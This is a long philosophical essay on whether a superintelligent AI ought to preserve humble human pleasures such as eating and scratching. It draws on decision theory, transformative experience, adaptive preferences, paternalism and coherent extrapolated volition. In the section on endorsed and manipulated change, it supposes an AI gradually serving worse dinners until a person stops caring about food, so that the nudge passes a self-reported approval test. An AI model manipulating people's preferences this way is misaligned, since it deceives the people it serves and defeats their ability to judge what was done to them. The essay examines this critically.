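The hardest part is setting the weights. In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), Burri points out that, on Pettigrew's account, rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. Pettigrew does argue that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves whose memories and values are closer to one's present ones. In his example, Fernando can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, though he expects that in retirement he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving closer selves more weight favors the commitment. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. Closeness favors the portraits in her case, but Burri thinks it reasonable to argue that Fernanda's later values deserve more weight because they are morally superior.

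Burri's suggestion doesn't help with MrMind, because enjoying dinner is neither morally better nor morally worse than being indifferent to it. A very long life makes the choice of weights even more important. If each of ten thousand years counts equally, his wishes this year have a ten-thousandth of the total weight. If the weights depend on closeness, the man who has to live in the redesigned body has almost no say. Neither result seems right. The formula is most useful for showing how much depends on the weights, and Burri doubts that decision theory can offer much practical guidance beyond that.

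### Changing by small steps

MrMind might never face one large decision about his appetite. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander tells a story about Gandhi, who refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Someone then offers him the same sum for a pill that would make him only 1 percent less reluctant to kill. He would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity, so he accepts.

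On reflection, Gandhi might be willing to take five such pills and no more. But after five pills he has only 95 percent of his original reluctance to kill, and he cares a little less about keeping it. If each successive version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 percent more murderous, he will eventually kill people in the streets of Delhi, even though no version of him accepted a change that he found alarming.

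Alexander's solution is a fence, a fairly arbitrary limit that a person commits to in advance. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills, or hand the things he treasures most to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The 95-percent Gandhi would like to move the fence to 90 percent, so it has to be hard for him to move.

The same arithmetic applies to a love of food. Suppose MrMind accepts a series of improvements to his body, each of which leaves him with 95 percent of the attachment to eating that he had just before it. After twenty changes, 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, of his original attachment remains, and after forty-five, less than a tenth. At one change per century, the first twenty would take two thousand years. These figures are illustrative, since nobody can measure an attachment so precisely, and some changes might make him like food more.

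Gradual loss is not always a harm. Grief and a former smoker's cravings also fade gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as a series of small steps. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee or dinner together doesn't transform anyone, but after decades the two people may have become what neither could have imagined. Gandhi's series is a disaster because of where it ends, while MrMind's ends with a man who doesn't much care for dinner. That harms nobody else and may not harm him.

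The story does show that a person can consent to every step without ever considering the total change. MrMind could guard against this by comparing himself with who he was at the start, as well as with who he was a year ago. Once a century, the AI could show him his original request and ask whether he was glad to have moved so far from it. If he also wanted a limit on how far he could change, a sensible one would be the last point at which he could still enjoy a meal if he tried one.

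### Changes nobody can assess beforehand

It is difficult to compare two lives after living only one of them. In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire. Their friends, who have all become vampires, say that they love it and would never go back, but that a human cannot understand what it is like. Paul argues that the person cannot choose rationally by comparing how the two lives would feel, because they cannot know how life as a vampire would feel. The friends' enthusiasm is also a questionable guide, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

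Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes who they are. Tasting durian, a pungent Asian fruit, for the first time is only epistemically transformative, and it makes little difference to a person's life. Learning to hear with a cochlear implant may be transformative in both ways for a man who was born deaf and has built much of his life around the Deaf community.

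Ata promised MrMind pleasures far better than any he could imagine. MrMind was therefore in the same position as the person choosing whether to become a vampire, and he had no way to check ata's claim. Losing hunger is a milder case, because most people have lost their appetite for a few days while ill. They have some idea of what it is like, but not of what a thousand healthy years without hunger would be like.

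Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Zimmerman and Ullman's argument that someone who has tried green and red grapes can make an informed guess about the taste of an unfamiliar yellow one. It also reports Moss's point, which supports Paul, that other people's reports give a person reliable odds only if that person is not exceptional in some relevant way. If 90 percent of people who gave up hunger were delighted, MrMind still could not assume that his own chance of being delighted was 90 percent, because he had formally asked to keep hunger, which few of them would have done before giving it up.

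Paul advises choosing based on whether one wants to discover who one will become. That would suit muflax or ata better than MrMind, who said he was not tempted. On her account, MrMind's lack of curiosity is as respectable a reason to decline as ata's curiosity is to accept.

### Wanting what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable as his model for "adaptive preferences", wishes that shrink to fit what a person can get through a process the person does not control or notice. He contrasted this with deliberately shaping one's own desires, as a Stoic might, and with learning from experience. A person who has tried both city and country life may settle on the country for good, but the fox would probably want the grapes again if it could reach them.

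Elster's idea gives the strongest reason not to remove anything because of ata's forecast. If an AI stopped providing food, many people would miss it for a while and then stop wanting it. The designer could then say that the forecast had come true, even though removing the food had made it true. Losing interest in a pleasure is good evidence that someone has found something better only if the pleasure was available the whole time.

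Adaptation can also happen without a designer. Suppose MrMind's friends give up eating one by one. Nobody has taken his food away, but he no longer has company at dinner, and after some decades he stops bothering with it. His friends have done nothing wrong, but he has adapted to losing half of what he liked about dinner.

Elster's point also applies to MrMind. Nobody can have ata's grander pleasures yet, and MrMind called the pursuit of ever more fun "childish", which is close to what the fox said about the grapes. His contentment with food and rest may itself have adapted to the only pleasures within his reach. The way to find out is to offer him the new pleasures while he keeps the old ones.

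### Endorsed change and manipulated change

Asking people afterward whether they are glad to have changed is a poor way to detect manipulation. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for government "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. A nudge passes if the people it steers judge themselves better off. Paul and Sunstein later worried that some nudges change what people value, so that people approve of the nudge only because it has worked on them. An AI that served MrMind slightly worse dinners each year until he stopped caring about food would pass the test.

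In the Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), Paul raises a similar question about social media. People deciding how to engage with it can go by the preferences they have now or by those they will have once they are users.

Asking whether a change came from inside or outside the person doesn't help much. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less. He admires his friend Gail's balance and knows that his tastes will drift toward hers if he spends more time with her. The influence is external and gradual, but Giang wants the change before it happens and knows how it will come about, so it is hard to see anything wrong with it. By contrast, an illness that destroys someone's appetite comes from within, but hardly anyone would call that a free choice.

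It would be too strict to require everyone to want a change in advance, as Giang does. People come to love gardening or opera without having planned to, and MrMind may drift away from metal music just as innocently. A weaker condition is that nobody hid the cause of the change or took away the alternatives to bring it about. If that condition were met, MrMind at four thousand could learn the whole history of his lost appetite without finding that anyone had tricked him.

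A clever manipulator could get around even this by removing MrMind's resentment along with his hunger. MrMind might then read about the worsening dinners and feel indifferent. His indifference should not count for much, since the manipulator produced it too. MrMind before the first bad dinner is a better judge, and his written request leaves little doubt about what he would have said.

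## Is it enough to leave the choice open?

If nobody tampers with MrMind's wishes or hides anything from him, Ata's right to choose one's own fun seems to be enough, because people who like dinner can have it and everyone else can do something they prefer. In *Natural wireheadings*, wedrifid accepted this, provided that no AI forces bowels on people who don't want them. Another member agreed, and hoped that an AI would also leave MrMind's digestion alone.

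Together they were asking for two protections. People who want a bodily pleasure need access to it, which takes more than the absence of a rule against it. People who don't want the pleasure, or the need behind it, need an exemption. These protections rarely conflict over digestion, since MrMind can empty his bowels whether or not wedrifid has bowels.

### Options in name only

Women in Victorian London could legally spend the day in town, but nearly all the public toilets were for men, so many women could not go far from home. Historians call this the "urinary leash". A city whose residents had given up bowels would have no reason to build toilets. MrMind would be free to keep his bowels and to go wherever he liked, but keeping them would make it hard for him to spend long away from home.

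The same could happen to dinner. Physical food needs land, water and something to grow it, and if nearly everyone has switched to virtual meals, MrMind may have to outbid people who want the land for computers. Or the supply may stop. Kodak stopped making Kodachrome slide film in 2009, and the last laboratory that developed it stopped doing so at the end of 2010. People with leftover rolls could still take pictures, but could no longer have them developed in color.

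An option is also worth little to someone who has never heard of it. A person who grows up among people who never eat might see hunger on a list of ten million available experiences and have no reason to consider it. Someone who does know about eating may no longer have a body that can enjoy it, which is again the problem of irreversible changes. Taking the option may also isolate a person. If MrMind's neighbors come to find chewing disgusting, he can still eat, but perhaps only alone.

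Every way of life has some drawbacks, so it would be too strict to say that MrMind's option is real only if it has none. A fairer standard is whether he can live his way about as easily as other people live theirs. An AI could meet that standard for food, toilets and information by providing them. The neighbors' disgust is much harder to deal with, because an AI could remove it only by changing how the neighbors feel.

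### Pleasures that need other people

A person can eat, rest and scratch alone, but sex usually requires someone else, and social laughter and "talking in a small, same-minded crowd" always do. Even if MrMind keeps his own sense of humor for ten thousand years, his friends might redesign their minds until his jokes bore them. They would only be using the freedom that wedrifid asked for, but MrMind would lose something on his list, even though nobody had touched his body or taken away any of his choices.

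An AI that had promised him laughter in company at every point in his future would then have trouble keeping its promise. Stopping his friends from changing or making them keep coming to dinner would violate their exemption. It could instead supply artificial companions. Muflax tested how much that would matter by imagining waking up to learn that everyone muflax had ever met was a sophisticated chatbot. Muflax felt only slight disappointment and counted this as weak evidence of not caring whether other people were real, but wondered whether the cause was having poor relationships and little to lose. MixedNuts thought that a single day in other people's lives contained more great things than MixedNuts's own brain could hold at its happiest, unless those people were clever chatbots. MrMind, who turned down other substitutes for the real thing, would probably agree with MixedNuts.

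In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky gives another reason to be wary. Other minds are among the most complicated things people deal with, so a world that spares people the trouble of dealing with each other makes their lives simpler, which he considered a step in the wrong direction. He was thinking of artificially perfect lovers, but companions at the table who always laugh would have the same effect.

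The AI might instead create new people who enjoy MrMind's company. But if they are really people, the AI has designed their wishes for his benefit, and they have as much right as his old friends to change and leave.

An AI can help willing people find each other without wronging anyone. If one person in a million has a certain taste, ten thousand people in a population of ten billion share it. Such matching would probably give MrMind somebody to laugh with for a very long time, but it would not give him back the friends he used to laugh with.

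So MrMind would be better off in one respect if other people had less freedom, and he would not be unusual in wanting that. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed that everyone should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with a similar liberty for others. *Dworkin on choice*, a set of class notes, reports the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's objection that most people want less liberty than this, because they would like to restrict things such as drug use and pollution. But while people who breathe polluted air have a complaint against the polluter, it is hard to see what complaint a man has against his friends when his loss is that he misses their old sense of humor.

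### Does an extra option ever hurt?

Yudkowsky argued in *Harmful Options* (2008) that a new option can make someone worse off even if they are free to ignore it, so offering MrMind a new pleasure might harm him. Yudkowsky granted that an ideally rational agent loses nothing when offered an alternative worse than what it is already doing. But a limited mind has to put effort into evaluating the options it rejects. A chess program, for example, needs only one line of code if its only legal move is the winning one. Yudkowsky added that someone who picks a dessert from a menu of fourteen will probably be less happy with it than someone who picks from two, because loss aversion makes passing up thirteen desserts feel worse than passing up one.

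Later research has weakened this part of Yudkowsky's case. He relied on research that the psychologist Barry Schwartz made famous in *The Paradox of Choice*. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments on having too many options and found an average effect close to zero, although results varied considerably between experiments. Yudkowsky also recalled an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests. In 2016 more than twenty laboratories jointly tested the underlying idea, that self-control wears people out, and found almost no effect. A long menu alone probably would not make MrMind's dinner less enjoyable.

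Yudkowsky's other example, which doesn't rest on those experiments, is an imagined computer game with a side corridor that lets the player skip every enemy and still collect all the rewards. The corridor is always visible out of the corner of the player's eye, and even a player who never took it would enjoy the game less. One reader recognized the feeling from *Skyrim*, where players can lower the difficulty at any time. He found the hard setting more satisfying overall, but was tempted to turn it down after every difficult battle.

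Yet marathon runners don't seem to mind that a bus could take them to the finish, and some woodcarvers still carve long after machine-made furniture became available. A bus passenger hasn't run a marathon, whereas Yudkowsky's corridor gives the player everything they were working for. Whether an easier option does harm therefore depends on what a person wants. Someone who eats dinner only for the pleasure may find it flat once a button offers far greater pleasure. MrMind wants the activities too, and the button doesn't provide those.

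### Temptation that never stops

An offer can do much more damage if a person may one day accept it. In *Devil's Offers* (2008), Yudkowsky discussed John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which superintelligent machines will give people nearly anything they ask for, including ruinous changes to their own brains. People have to be stern with themselves all their lives, because they could ruin themselves in one moment of weakness. He thought that even people strong enough to do this might not want to have to be so strong.

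Long lives make this problem worse. Suppose the chance that MrMind gives in to some permanent bliss on any given day is one in a million, an invented figure that makes him extraordinarily steadfast. Over ten thousand years he faces the offer about 3.65 million times, and the chance that he never gives in is 0.999999³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 2.6 percent. This hardly matters if he can undo the choice the next morning, but if he can't, being free to refuse every time gives him very little protection.

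James Miller, a commenter, pointed out that the novel already contains a remedy. Its characters can sign a "Werewolf Contract", which appoints a guardian who may use force to keep them from addictions and bad changes to their minds. Miller thought this better than a list of prohibitions because nobody can foresee every situation, while a guardian can look at what has happened. Yudkowsky asked what entitles a past self to coerce a future one, and whether people could also sign contracts to have themselves converted back to Christianity if they ever left it. The novel's hero is too proud to sign. Yudkowsky thought plenty of real people would also refuse out of pride, and that it would be cruel to let them suffer horribly for it.

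Yudkowsky preferred that the machines not offer such changes at all. People could still rewire their own pleasure centers, but they would have to work out the neuroscience themselves, and an AI might ban the textbooks for the most dangerous changes. He hoped that by the time people could do it, they would know better. A commenter, Cameron, replied that this forces people to learn about the most dangerous procedures by trial and error, without learning from anyone else's mistakes. Yudkowsky conceded that this was fair. Another reader observed that knowing how to make a change is easier than knowing how to repair one that has gone wrong. This also counts against the scheme, because a clever person might work out how to make a change and still ruin herself.

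### Having to explain why one still eats

People can also be pressured to give up an old pleasure they would have been happy to keep. In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher David Velleman described how such pressure can arise when patients have the option of euthanasia. He argued that the option could harm patients even if they never made mistakes about what is best for them.

Part of his argument, which comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and from Gerald Dworkin, is that having an option can leave a person worse off even if he chooses wisely. A union leader loses bargaining power if his members give him the authority to accept a pay cut. A night cashier who can open the safe gives robbers a reason to threaten him. He may be right to open it at gunpoint and still wish that nobody had given him the combination.

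Velleman adds that offering people a choice can take away something they had by default. Someone invited to dinner can accept or refuse, but can no longer simply be absent. Refusing may be worse than going, even if staying at home uninvited would have been best. Similarly, nobody now asks a sick person to justify being alive. Velleman thought that once doctors formally offer death, others will see survival as the patient's choice and may expect reasons for it. A patient who cannot give reasons that satisfy them risks losing their respect and conversation, which by then may be most of what makes life worth living.

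MrMind's hunger is a much smaller example. He gets hungry by default, so nobody asks him why. Once there is a cheap and safe treatment for hunger, staying hungry will be his choice, and his friends may ask why they have to stop for lunch on his account. People without smartphones already face a mild version of this. Nobody forbids them to do without, but they have to keep explaining themselves when they use a bank or park a car. MrMind might reasonably decide that his appetite is no longer worth the arguments, although he would have been happiest if the subject had never come up.

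The comparison is limited because Velleman was writing about people who depend on others for care, and whose relatives may face heavy emotional strain and expense. MrMind's friends would only have to wait half an hour, and he could also find friends who eat. *‘Alive by default’* (2019), a critical assessment of Velleman's argument, describes the burden as having to justify oneself to one's "epistemic peers", roughly people whose judgment is as good as one's own. MrMind seemed untroubled that most of the forum found his tastes odd, so he may be less exposed to this burden than most people. Someone who liked dinner just as much but hated to seem backward would be more exposed to it.

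Asking people first whether they want the offer doesn't help, because they learn of the offer from the question. Velleman concluded that society should at most permit doctors to offer euthanasia or grant a request for it, and never require them to. An AI that followed this policy would not mention that it could remove hunger, and might refuse to do so even when asked. That would protect MrMind but leave others worse off, because Wedrifid's exemption would depend on the AI's discretion, and someone with a chronic itch might never learn that relief existed.

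Velleman accepted that some harmful options have to stay. He would keep the right to refuse medical treatment, even though it puts some patients under the same pressure, because people have a right not to be drugged or cut open against their will. If people have a comparable right over their own appetites, as Sandberg argued, the option of dropping hunger has to stay too, and others can at most soften the pressure on MrMind.

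### The case for leaving options alone

Opponents of paternalism begin by asking who decides which options are harmful. One commenter on *Harmful Options* asked whom people would trust to remove their choices. Another answered that adults are very rarely justified in removing choices from other adults who haven't chosen to trust them, and that parents are an exception because they know so much more than their children. A superintelligent AI would also know much more than the people it looked after, so this answer doesn't settle whether it could justifiably remove their choices.

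Yudkowsky was willing to trust a benevolent superintelligence to withhold certain choices. He wrote that gravity never asks people whether they would like to float off into space and die, and nobody calls it a tyrant. But an AI's designers, unlike gravity, have opinions about how people should live. If an AI may withhold permanent bliss as a harmful temptation, the same reasoning would let it withhold potato chips, which Yudkowsky criticized harshly, and then perhaps dinner. MrMind feared something very close to this when he wrote his request.

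I think the most practical argument against paternalism came from a commenter on *Devil's Offers*, who argued that a free society can contain a restricted one. Anyone in a free society who wants fewer low-value choices around them can tell an AI to remove them, but nobody in a restricted society can ask for the missing options back. The commenter still wanted the AI to refuse a few extreme requests, such as eternal torture or the removal of one's sense of boredom. Another reader asked how to tell which requests are horrifying enough to refuse, and whether choosing to live forever without friends would be one of them.

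People underestimate how much they will change, which is another reason to keep options they don't expect to use. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to see their current favorite band in ten years, and the average answer was $129. Other people said they would pay only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years earlier. The finding supports ata's forecast that he will lose interest, and MrMind may likewise tire of the metal and rap on his list. But people who give up dinner, sure they will never want it again, may also be wrong.

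This reply is a good argument against removing options, but it is much weaker against Velleman, who never claimed that people choose badly. If MrMind uses a personal setting to stop the AI from making him offers, his friends will still be impatient at lunch.

### Defaults and delays

The least intrusive remedy is a good default. If everyone alive keeps the appetite they have unless they ask to lose it, MrMind can keep enjoying dinner without doing anything. Defaults strongly influence what people do, even when opting out is easy. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that after an American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, 86 percent of them participated, compared with 49 percent of employees hired the year before. Both groups were free to join or leave.

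The power of a default is also its drawback, because whoever sets the default decides for everybody who never gets around to choosing. Some people who would be happier without hunger will put up with it for centuries. No default is neutral for children, who can't be asked and have to start life either with needs or without them. A default also can't put people back in the position of Velleman's uninvited guest, who stays away without having chosen to. Once everyone knows about the alternative, keeping one's appetite is still a choice, though a less conspicuous one if most people do the same.

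Delays protect against moments of weakness. Commenters on *Devil's Offers* suggested that changes could reverse themselves unless the person confirms them, as a computer screen returns to its old resolution after a few seconds. They also suggested requiring people to spend ten continuous hours, or even a tenth of their lives, on a dangerous decision. If MrMind had to say yes to permanent bliss twice, a year apart, and his weak days were independent of each other, the chance of his ever accepting it in ten thousand years would fall from about 97 percent to roughly 1 in 270,000.

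One weak day makes another more likely. Someone who is grieving may say yes in March and mean it just as much the following March. There is some evidence that even short delays help prevent impulsive acts. In 2017 Michael Luca and colleagues estimated that waiting periods of a few days for buying handguns had reduced gun homicides in American states by about 17 percent, but choosing whether to keep an appetite is a very different sort of decision. Delay also harms people whose reasons are good, such as someone whose itch has kept them awake for years and who would have to endure it throughout the waiting period.

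### Communities with a way out

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the 1974 book that contains the experience machine, Nozick argued that no single society could be best for everyone. He listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Picasso, and asked whether one kind of life would suit them all. His utopia was a framework in which people can start their own communities or join others. A community may make its rules for members as strict as it likes, but it can't stop anyone from leaving.

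This is the only remedy that deals properly with Velleman's problem. In a village where everyone eats, nobody has to justify eating. The village can pay for its own kitchens and toilets and keep out tempting offers. It can also provide the company that an AI cannot promise to MrMind alone. But he still depends on others. In Nozick's model, people admit only those they want to live with, so MrMind can join a small group of like-minded people only if they want him there.

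*A free Utopia*, a 2012 LessWrong post, proposed a looser version with an AI police force and four laws against harming people, damaging their property, restricting their freedom, or plotting to do any of these. Communities could make further rules, but members could ignore them at the risk of expulsion. Readers hated the post, and one wondered whether it was satire. The most useful criticism was that the AI police might interpret "freedom" disastrously, for instance by stopping people from talking because information can narrow what a listener is likely to do. The same critic asked what would happen if human happiness required a fifth law. Nozick's framework relies on fewer definitions, but somebody still has to decide what counts as preventing a person from leaving.

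The right to leave can exist in name only. A person who leaves the eating village may lose every friend they have, and may arrive elsewhere with a body that the buildings there weren't designed for. Children in the village haven't chosen to live there. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the children might want something else, and that the decision could shut them out of the modern world. The same objection would apply to a village that kept children from hearing about life without hunger. But telling them would mean letting in some of the offers that the village was founded to keep out.

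### Rules that stay the same for everyone

A superintelligent AI could also protect MrMind by watching over his life and adjusting things whenever his dinners were at risk. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that this kind of help can make a person's own efforts irrelevant. Suppose an AI wants a man to end up with at least $1,000,000, foresees that he will earn $999,750, and gives him the missing $250. His work made no difference to the total, even though he seems to have earned almost all of it, because the AI would have given him the full million if he had done nothing. Yudkowsky thought the AI would help him more and control him less if it gave him a flat $1,000,000 and let him keep whatever he earned on top.

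He therefore suggested that an AI might give people a world with better rules and otherwise stay out of their lives. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and plan around it, and people can fly airplanes because gravity is the same for every passenger. MrMind would live under a few general rules, such as that nobody may alter another person's body without consent and that anyone who is hungry can get food. The AI would make him no personal promise, but it also wouldn't manage his daily life.

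General rules handle unusual people badly, which is a serious drawback for someone with MrMind's tastes. A rule that supplies food may not provide a safe ancestral environment, and an AI that stays out of individual lives cannot step in when he is an exception. One commenter also doubted that good enough rules could be simple. Rules that keep people safe and fed in every situation might become so complicated that they amounted to a mind, and people would then be living under an alien ruler that looked like a law of nature. Yudkowsky answered that judges' reasoning is also very complicated, but people can predict it because they reason in similar ways. He admitted that this would help less with a much cleverer mind.

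### A way back

People who try a grander life could also have a standing right to return to their old one. This would make ata's experiment much safer, since MrMind could try the new pleasures without risking the loss of his dinners. It would also do more than mere permission to keep his old life available, because somebody would have to go on maintaining farms, kitchens and bodies that can use them. That burden would fall on everyone, including people who never return.

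A less obvious drawback of leaving a way back is that it always stays in view, like the corridor Yudkowsky described. In 2002 Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert published an experiment in which photography students chose one of their own prints to keep. Students who could exchange their print later liked it less than those who could not, yet most preferred to have the option. Changing one's body is a much larger decision than choosing a print, but someone who knows she can have her hunger back at any time may also never quite settle into living without it. Even so, for a change this large, the option seems worth keeping.

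The right would also cover less than its name suggests. If MrMind came back after a thousand years, an AI could restore his stomach and cook everything he used to like, but it could not oblige the people he used to eat with to come back too.

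## Would an AI that follows human preferences keep these pleasures without being told to?

If a powerful AI found out what people wanted and acted on it, no one would have to promise a right to return or the farms and kitchens needed to support it. Billions of people like dinner, so the AI would keep dinner. Muflax made this argument against MrMind's request. In Muflax's description, the AI's builders would put almost no human values into it directly. It would study people until it understood what they valued and then pursue that, so anyone's present opinions about fun, including MrMind's, would hardly matter.

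Vladimir Nesov, who denied that fun theory was a rulebook for an AI, described a similar division of labor in his comment on Alicorn's post. Programmers would supply a method for working out the rules. The rules themselves would have to be instructions for arranging atoms, so they would have little in common with an essay about challenge and novelty. If Nesov was right about what the builders would do, nobody meant to install the document that MrMind feared.

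An AI that studied people might even treat simple pleasures better than a theorist would. Under the same post, a commenter called taw claimed that people in literary utopias spend zero hours watching videos of kittens, while people in a real utopia would want hundreds. Taw added that when nearly everything is available, as on the internet, people mostly choose cute, funny and ordinary things that no "self-respecting utopia writer" would mention. Another reader pointed out that people can also get addicted to the internet. That is a fair objection to inferring values from behavior alone, though an AI could presumably also check whether people enjoyed what they watched.

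### Where the builders' taste could still get in

MrMind had already granted that a friendly AI would respect his wishes, and doubted only that the forum's members would build one. Muflax's comments show how a builder's taste could influence an AI even if the builders write no values down, a condition that would otherwise seem to make the doubt misplaced. Muflax suspected nearly everyone of mistaking means for ends, and expected people's real values to turn out to be "much, much simpler". If muflax built an AI to study people, it would probably look for a few simple values. It might classify MrMind's fondness for scratching as just another way to get a feeling and give him a better one, even though muflax had written nothing about scratching into it.

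In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that programmers deserve no larger vote on the future than anyone else. He admitted that they would still influence it enormously, since handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision. His later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of a builder who thinks volcano lairs are neat and has the AI provide one for everybody. The builder is being a jerk to people who don't want one, though not being selfish. MrMind similarly feared that hard problems would be imposed on people who don't want them.

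The builders' taste could also matter just before the AI acts, if they look at the future it predicts and decide whether to let it proceed. Yudkowsky considered appointing one person, a "Last Judge", to look and answer only yes or no. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such a system, look at the result and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat. Similarly, a judge who loved complexity might see millions of people dozing after lunch and wrongly conclude that the AI had failed. However, without this check, nobody would notice a real failure before the AI acted.

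### What coherent extrapolated volition is

The proposal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He uses "extrapolating" for working out what Fred would choose if he knew better.

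An AI would predict what everyone alive would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. If Fred knew more, he would know where the diamond is. If someone building an elaborate contraption to reach a banana thought faster, they would see that three ropes would do. The third change concerns desires that people would rather not have. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI should not count the wish to kill. The last change matters because people develop in company, so a prediction of how someone would turn out alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide.

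The AI would then act where these improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky would count how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. He used "spread" for cases where nobody can predict what a person would want, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the person as they are now. If humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. Arbital gives the example of people who all want to avoid being killed by a rogue AI but disagree about pizza toppings. A friendly AI should save their lives without interfering in their choice of toppings.

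Yudkowsky meant this system only as a starting point. It would first be asked what sort of AI, or other arrangement, people would want instead, and it might then replace itself entirely. He guessed that people would want it to give civilization emergency first aid without deciding their futures for them. If he was right, the system would have little to do with whether people keep pleasures such as eating dinner.

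### Dinner and digestion

If the system did consider food, people's enjoyment of eating should easily survive, since they know what food is like, care about it, and rarely wish they didn't. Yudkowsky also thought that preventing something should require less agreement than steering people toward it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's unimaginably advanced later selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to make people today fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes they have. By the same reasoning, an AI should be reluctant to remove people's appetites and should readily listen to anyone who objects.

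MrMind could not have relied on that rule, though, because Yudkowsky partly withdrew it before he published. He had come to think that rules about agreement and influence belonged to the design of a pleasant world, which people could choose later. He would include them in the starting design only if they did not make that design too hard to change. For example, a rule that requires compromise is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise on how to remove it.

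Fewer people would ask to keep the humbler pleasures on the list. Perhaps one person in a thousand would insist on keeping the relief of emptying the bowels, but the other 999 would lose almost nothing by letting that person keep it. Arbital makes a similar point about animals. If most people have no great wish to hurt animals, a small group that strongly opposes hurting them should be able to prevent it without taking control of the AI. A wish as mild and private as MrMind's should be at least as easy to satisfy, as long as the system takes into account how strongly people feel and the pleasure takes little land or labor to provide.

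Giving weight to strong feelings can also go badly wrong. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to a method in which groups bargain and a randomly chosen group takes over if they fail to agree. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. The others would give up nearly everything in the bargaining to avoid a 1 percent chance of hell. A system that protects MrMind therefore has to treat wishes about one's own life differently from wishes about other people's lives. His wishes are mostly about his own life, though his need for someone to laugh with involves other people.

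That distinction would be a kind of right, and Yudkowsky refused to build rights into the starting design. A questioner, Christian Rovner, worried that an 80 percent majority might strip the other 20 percent of their vote, or make sure they grew up to be like the majority. Yudkowsky agreed that his design allowed this. He expected the system's successor to contain a bill of rights, but thought that if he wrote down ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong. He also rejected a design that followed each person's volition, because humanity could move from a collective system to an individual one but not back, so a mistake in the individual system would last forever.

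This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it means the proposal doesn't guarantee that MrMind would keep his pleasures, because that depends on a prediction about billions of people.

### Would an improved MrMind still want to scratch?

A person's improved wishes may leave out something they want now. If MrMind knew what ata's grander pleasures were like, he might stop caring about itches. If he had matured further alongside people who loved puzzles, he might have come to love puzzles too. The order in which he learned things could also matter. He might never see the point of dinner if he discovered the new pleasures first, but he might find them showy if he had already spent another century enjoying good dinners.

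Becoming more the person he wishes he were should help MrMind keep these pleasures because, unlike a dieter who wishes not to crave sugar, he wants to be someone who enjoys eating and dozing. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to count only the desires a person would want it to count, so MrMind has some say in how the AI improves him. If he would turn out differently depending on the order in which he learned things, that is spread, a reason for the AI to leave his options open.

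Another reply, from a commenter in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is that the AI would ask the improved selves what their less advanced originals should want, rather than what they want for themselves. People often recommend a film they enjoyed without wanting to see it again. Similarly, an improved MrMind who had lost all interest in dinner could still tell the AI to let the original MrMind have dinner.

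His advice might be less kind than that. A reader of the Arbital page mentions the philosopher David Sobel's objection that an ideal adviser might recommend death. The original person might want to die on seeing how poor their life was compared with a perfect one, and the adviser would know it. The reader suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the original person could acquire with enough time. The adviser would then see the original person as misinformed but able to learn, and would have no reason to think their life hopeless. The advice would be gentler, but the adviser could still conclude that scratching was a waste of MrMind's time.

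MrMind had heard the arguments from ata and muflax and still disagreed. Yudkowsky thought that such disagreement should settle the matter between human beings, because people are bad at predicting each other's improved wishes and too eager to interfere for someone's own good. He thought an AI needed different precautions, since it might grant a wish that would kill the person making it. That danger is a good reason to override Fred when he makes a fatal wish, but a poor reason to override someone who wants to eat lunch.

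### A list, a choice or a better self

MrMind's own suggestion comes closest to a fixed list of protected pleasures. A list is easy to understand and hard to reinterpret, but it protects only what somebody remembered to write down. Yudkowsky made this point about attempts to give an AI ten commandments. He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so even if ten were conveyed perfectly, the AI would disregard the rest. MrMind's list of eleven items leaves out hot baths, stretching and the smell of rain. An AI that protected only what is on the list could remove all three, and he might not notice right away.

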